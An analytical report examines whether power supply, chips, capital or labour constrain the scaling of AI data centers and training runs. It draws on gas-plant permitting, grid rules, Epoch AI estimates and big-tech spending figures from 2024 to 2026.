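Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a campus for OpenAI, has had more trouble. In November 2025 the developer applied for permission to build two gas plants, with emission limits just below 250 tons each. One plant's equipment could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developer asked for a cap of 248.9. State regulators thought such a narrow margin would be impossible to enforce, so the developer lowered both caps to 245. The state then received about 7,155 public comments and agreed to a hearing. In April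 2026 the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would cut nitrogen oxides to about 37 tons a year.

The delays continued when the state's supreme court suspended the new permit proceedings in August and refused in September to let them resume. The campus also lacked fuel. Its pipeline was due in service on August 15 but still had no approved route by then. The pipeline company moved the date to February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expected gas in April or May.

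### Aschenbrenner's gas calculation

Aschenbrenner thought gas could power even the 100 GW cluster he projected for 2030. The Marcellus and Utica shale around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day, enough to generate nearly 150 GW in ordinary generators or 250 GW in combined-cycle plants. He estimated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, each producing 10 million cubic feet a day. One rig drills about three wells a month, so 40 rigs could finish them in ten months. The power plants would cost about $100 billion, at just under $1,000 per kilowatt, and combined-cycle plants would take about two years to build. He concluded that the barriers were "entirely self-made", by which he meant climate commitments and regulation.

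The well count is a little low by his own figures. If 36 billion cubic feet of gas yields 250 GW, 100 GW takes 14.4 billion cubic feet, or 1,440 wells. Ordinary generators would need about 2,400 wells. But 40 rigs could drill even that many in only 20 months, so his main point about the gas holds.

The power plants are the weak part of his plan, as he partly foresaw when he called generators and turbines the harder problem. Two years is still about right for construction, but it leaves out the wait for a turbine. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that in 2026 a gas plant takes four years or more to develop, and a combined-cycle plant up to six. A company that followed his plan in mid-2026 would probably get its first large plants between 2030 and 2032. The full 100 GW would also use up about a year and a half of the world's turbine production. Costs have risen too. According to Lahvis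 and colleagues, some estimates for new combined-cycle plants had reached about $3,000 per kilowatt by early 2026, which would raise his $100 billion figure to $300 billion.

"Entirely self-made" is a much more accurate description of permits and the interconnection queue than of turbine manufacturing capacity. Companies have already relaxed one of the barriers he named. Google, long the most reluctant of the large technology companies to burn gas on site, is now installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a single campus. Each company that does the same lengthens the wait for turbines.

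### Solar with batteries

Solar panels and batteries need no pipeline, turbine or air permit for combustion. Solar and other clean projects already in advanced development can connect and start operating within one to two years, according to ACP's *The Cost of No New Clean Power in PJM* (2026), though ACP is a trade group for the clean power industry.

The data center company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small AI site this way in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025. It has 12 megawatts of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used electric-car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the site was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, while the US grid averages about 99.93 percent. At those rates, the site would be without power for roughly 70 hours a year, compared with about six for the grid.

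Scale is the larger obstacle. Powering a 1 GW load through a 14-hour winter night takes 14,000 megawatt-hours of storage, more than 200 times what the Sparks site has, and cloudy days require more. An off-grid solar site also needs extra safety equipment, because circuit breakers detect a short circuit by the surge of current it causes, and batteries and solar panels may supply too little current to trip them. For now, batteries on large off-grid sites mostly support gas plants by smoothing out sudden changes in demand.

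### Using less power at the peak

A data center can also use less power when the grid is at its limit. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated how much new demand existing US power systems could take on if new customers cut back at peaks. It covered 22 areas that serve about 95 percent of US demand. If new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their maximum annual use, the grid could take on 76 GW of new demand, about a tenth of the national peak. At 1 percent, it could take on 126 GW, as Utility Dive reported.

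For a data center that otherwise always runs at full power, 0.25 percent equals about 22 hours of shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half power. The estimate doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis's forecast of negative headroom, because that forecast is about customers who expect full power at all times.

Duke's Nicholas Institute calls the result a first-order estimate. The estimate compares total demand in each area with what planners are prepared to serve, so a particular site may still be served by an overloaded line. Data center companies have also had little reason to volunteer to cut their power use, because idle chips earn nothing and, under PJM's older rules, a large data center taking standard service usually had to wait for every upgrade anyway. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible data centers could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles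 to slow adoption in the near term.

### New grid rules

US regulators began to change those incentives in December 2025, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers built beside power plants. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, the order includes an interim service that lets such a site start before the upgrades are finished if it accepts interruptions.

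Texas approved its own rules in June 2026. A data center there can build 1,000 MW of demand, agree never to take more than 100 MW from the grid, and generate the rest itself. Another option lets a site connect at full size if the grid operator can reduce its power use when lines are congested. For example, a 150 MW site might have to drop to 100 MW until new lines remove the limit.

On June 18 FERC told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for connecting large customers or propose better ones. The orders themselves did not change any rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, and they don't bind utilities outside those regions. The operators had until mid-August to respond and could ask for a pause until mid-November.

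Experience with power plants suggests that flexible service speeds up connection only if the grid operator also changes how it studies the plants. Texas lets plants connect quickly if they accept that the operator may limit their output when lines are full. Other grids offer a similar option, but pv magazine's *ERCOT outperformed on interconnection in 2024 likely due to connect and manage* (2026) reports that it has not been significantly faster there. One likely reason is that those operators study flexible plants in much the same way as other plants.

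In June, FERC also accepted a fast track for new power plants in PJM, with studies that take about ten months. It is open to at most ten projects a year, and Advanced Energy United's *PJM Stalled the Clean Energy Transition* objects that the fast track's conditions effectively exclude new wind, solar and storage. The group represents clean energy companies, which would lose from the exclusion. Gas plants that qualify will finish their studies sooner but will still need turbines.

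## Whether power has bound before money, chips and labour

One buyer paid 46 percent extra, all costs included, for another customer's place in the queue for gas turbines. Buyers can afford prices like that because power costs little compared with the chips it runs. This is a serious objection to Zuckerberg's argument. If a company that can buy the chips can also pay for fast power, money should run short before power does.

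### What power costs

In 2024 Epoch AI calculated what AI developers would pay for power if they had to build all their own gas plants. An H100 chip cost about $30,000 and needed 1,700 W, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture most of its carbon dioxide. Enough generating capacity for one chip therefore cost roughly $1,500 to $4,000, and running the plant added about $2,000. With carbon capture, the total was about $6,000, or 20 percent of the price of the chip.

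Epoch AI expected that share to double by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more energy-efficient. Computing per dollar doubled every two years, and computing per watt every three. Over six years, a dollar would buy 8 times as much computing, while each operation would take a quarter of the power. A dollar's worth of chips would therefore draw twice as much power, raising the share from 20 percent to 40.

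The $2,000 would not cover a chip's electricity for its whole life. At the 17 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed, $2,000 powers an H100 for about 290 days, and four years of electricity would cost about $10,000. But the 17 cents includes carbon capture and a 100 percent markup. A company with its own plant and no carbon capture would pay about 4.5 cents. The plant and four years of running it would cost about $4,200 per chip, or 14 percent of the chip's price.

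Gas plants have since become more expensive. At $3,000 per kilowatt, a high estimate from early 2026, the plant alone would cost $5,100 per H100. That is still modest, especially since the chips are only about half the cost of a large cluster, according to Situational Awareness.

By the end of 2025, Epoch AI's researchers thought the industry was worrying too much about power. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), by Anson Ho and three colleagues, calls power "less of a bottleneck than you think". It disputes the common claim that China will win the AI race by default because it builds power plants well and the United States builds them badly, and cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and *Situational Awareness* as examples of that reasoning. Ostrovsky argued in July 2026 that energy is cheap next to hardware, so operators willing to pay for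 chips can probably pay for power too. His example was xAI's quick start with gas turbines in Memphis.

The objection holds for anything a company can get sooner by paying more, such as a rented turbine or an engine, but it is much weaker for a pipeline route, an air permit or a transmission line, where paying more may not help.

Waiting for power is also very expensive compared with the power itself. Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, puts an AI lab's yearly spending on a gigawatt data center at $10 billion to $13 billion. At that rate, the owner of an unpowered site misses out on around $1 billion in rent each month, though it loses less if it can delay its chip orders or use the chips elsewhere. An owner who paid 46 percent more for a $2 billion power plant would recover the extra $920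 million if the power came about a month earlier. Companies that still wait years for power probably do so because no supplier can deliver it sooner.

### How forecasters ranked the limits in 2024

Epoch AI compared four limits on the largest training run in 2030: power, chips, training data and the "latency wall", the minimum time a model needs for calculations that must happen one after another.

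| Limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that power would probably be the first of the four limits to bind, followed by chips, but that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which continued the existing trend, was still likely to be feasible. Power would therefore not necessarily slow the trend. The ranges for the four limits overlap so much that the order could easily be different.

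Epoch AI ranked power as the first constraint partly because it assumed that nobody would build more generating capacity than utilities and analysts already expected. It thought a developer willing to pay for new power stations and plan three to five years ahead could get significantly more. It also left investment decisions out of the analysis. The ranking therefore supports the view that power would run short before chips, but it doesn't test Zuckerberg's claim that power, not capital, limits AI scaling.

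Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that willingness to spend didn't seem to be holding back training clusters, and that "Where do I find 10GW?" was a favorite topic of conversation in San Francisco. He said a company might wait a year for chips, but that power, land, permits and construction took much longer. He called power "the binding constraint" but thought the United States could solve the problem with natural gas. These views are compatible because a shortage can limit scaling until someone builds the missing supply.

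He considered chips a smaller problem because AI used less than 10 percent of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. But he expected trouble with advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and with making that memory, known as high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI was worried about both too. TSMC was more than doubling its main packaging capacity during 2024, and memory makers had sold nearly all their high-bandwidth output until 2026.

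*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes electricity as the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. But it takes this as its starting premise, so it shows how widely people held the view more than it adds evidence for it.

### The first gigawatt site

Epoch AI has estimated the size of the largest AI data center operating at each date since mid-2024. Axel Campos and Ben Cottier published the series in September 2026. They measure size by IT power, which is the capacity available to chips, servers and related equipment, excluding cooling.

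| Date of record | Site | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 278 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 946 |
| October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 |

The October figure was a projection when Campos and Cottier published it, but Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as operating at that size in November. Including cooling, the site probably passed a gigawatt in March. Epoch AI usually adds about 20 percent to IT power at Amazon's data centers, which brings 910 MW to about 1,090 MW.

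Zuckerberg said in April 2024 that a gigawatt site was "only a matter of time" but wouldn't come the next year. Both predictions appear to have been right. New Carlisle's estimated power in December 2025, including cooling, would have had to be about a third higher to reach a gigawatt. Such estimates are rough, and each has about a 20 percent chance of being off by more than a factor of 1.4.

The record has grown about 2.3x a year, so any power shortage slowed construction without stopping it. The growth doesn't prove that power was plentiful, because companies might have built even faster with more of it.

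Campos and Cottier found that the three record-setting sites due in 2028 would have about half the power that the trend predicts. Fitting a line to the projected sites gives growth of 1.5x a year. They treat this as weak evidence of a slowdown because it depends on five sites that companies haven't finished. The data also can't show whether the cause is a lack of power, tighter budgets, or a preference for several smaller sites.

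Construction dates can also slip. Epoch AI once expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully running by September 2027, but its November 2026 ranking puts the date in the second quarter of 2028, though the plans may have grown in the meantime. Still, Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build a gigawatt data center in two years or less.

Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have improved. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3x a year. If the largest site's power grew only 1.5x a year and chips kept getting 40 percent more efficient each year, its computing capacity would still double annually.

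### Growth in training compute

The largest training runs also kept growing at their earlier rate until mid-2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading machines had kept up with the largest runs, whose compute grew 4x to 5x a year. In mid-2026 the largest run on record was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data. That was about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, released 28 months before Grok 4, so the record had grown about 4x a year between the two.

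Another year at that rate would have brought it to 2 × 10²⁷. The list included no run of that size, but developers often don't disclose these figures, so its absence is weak evidence that growth has slowed. Companies may also choose smaller runs for reasons unrelated to power. OpenAI's GPT-5 used only about a sixth as much compute as the earlier GPT-4.5.

More recent figures cover total computing rather than single runs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, which was slower than in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing about 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

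### Short of power and short of chips

Microsoft is the clearest example of power running short before chips. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast in autumn 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. He said it lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling ready, so construction was part of the problem. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can’t Wait and Neither Can America* attributes an $80 billion backlog of Microsoft cloud orders to power constraints and reports that 26 percent of the data center capacity expected in the previous year was late. Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and benefits from this message, and it doesn't say how much of the delay was due to power.

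In *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, Mills (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs warning that the grid was becoming AI's biggest constraint. In September 2026, Musk forecast a shortfall of 15 GW in 2027, the power needed to run and cool almost 9 million H100s. SemiAnalysis had also expected US grids to run out of spare capacity by 2027, but both of these claims are forecasts.

Chips were also scarce in November 2026, when Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply, even though production was rising quickly. For example, shipments of the chips Broadcom makes with Google doubled, measured by computing power, between the second and third quarters. The International Energy Agency's November outlook listed shortages of memory and chip packaging as limits on data center growth, alongside late grid connections and scarce power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's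 *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

For a single cluster, only the smallest of Zuckerberg's three limits should bind, but several can bind at once across an industry, since one company may lack chips for a powered building while another lacks power for its chips. Companies also order chips to arrive when a building is due to open, so a power delay can reduce chip orders long before unused chips pile up in a warehouse. Microsoft could have added computing right away in late 2025 if it had had more powered buildings, but the evidence doesn't show that this was true of the whole industry throughout the period.

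A shortage of workers can delay both the data center and its power supply. Zuckerberg was complaining about this by 2026, but Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that high pay could draw enough workers to data centers for at least a few years. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. The argument seems plausible for general construction but less so for small specialized trades such as boilermakers, because training new ones takes time.

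### Whether money ran short

Spending kept rising through all these shortages. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta's combined capital expenditure was about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026 they planned up to about $740 billion, based on the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Not all of that is for AI, but the total exceeds the roughly $500 billion that Aschenbrenner forecast for AI investment worldwide in 2026, a forecast he admitted might seem fantastical. Horton's *AI is going to run out of power* (2026) cites an estimate of about $800 billion a year for data center construction.

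For some developers, money or caution about spending it mattered before power did. According to the summary of Dylan Patel's interview, Anthropic initially ordered computing capacity conservatively to avoid risking bankruptcy, and ended up with less access to good capacity than OpenAI. Both companies also relied on outside money. By the Dwarkesh Podcast's estimate, capital expenditure on their behalf in 2025 was about five times their combined revenue, with most of it coming from Amazon and Microsoft.

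By October 2026 the spending was straining even the largest companies. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that free cash flow had turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, meaning their capital expenditure exceeded the cash from their operations. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026).

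One autumn of falling share prices doesn't by itself overturn Zuckerberg's argument that power limits AI scaling before money does. Money would become the tighter limit if companies started turning down power and chips they could get because they no longer expected a good return.

Limits on power and capital also affect each other. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. If investors expect expensive chips to sit idle for lack of a building or power, they have good reason to spend less on them, so a power shortage can look like a capital shortage in company accounts.

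### A company's limit and a country's

A company without enough power can sometimes rent computing from one that has it. Anthropic uses capacity at both of xAI's Colossus sites and at Amazon's New Carlisle. Renting doesn't add to the country's power supply.

China is short of advanced chips rather than power, and plentiful electricity has not been enough to give it the largest AI data centers. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and wrote that people there treated the availability of energy as a given, as Fortune (2025) reported. Yet a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It uses Huawei's own chips, and the United States has restricted sales of the best American ones to China.

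The US government could probably secure more power for AI than any one company can. Epoch AI studied a hypothetical national AI project and concluded that such a project could find enough power for a very large training run without much difficulty, so chips would be the tighter limit for a while. The project might reach the scale Epoch AI had otherwise expected around 2030 by the end of 2027, largely by bringing the country's AI chips under one organization.

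Over a longer period, even a government would have to build a great deal of new supply. Horton takes a projection that US AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, and calculates that they would reach 500 GW by 2035 at the same pace. They would then need more electricity than all American customers buy today. As with EPRI's forecast, the starting figure of 5 GW is probably too low, and a higher one would make the projected growth slower. But data centers could not get close to 500 GW just by outbidding other customers, because there would not be that much existing power to buy.
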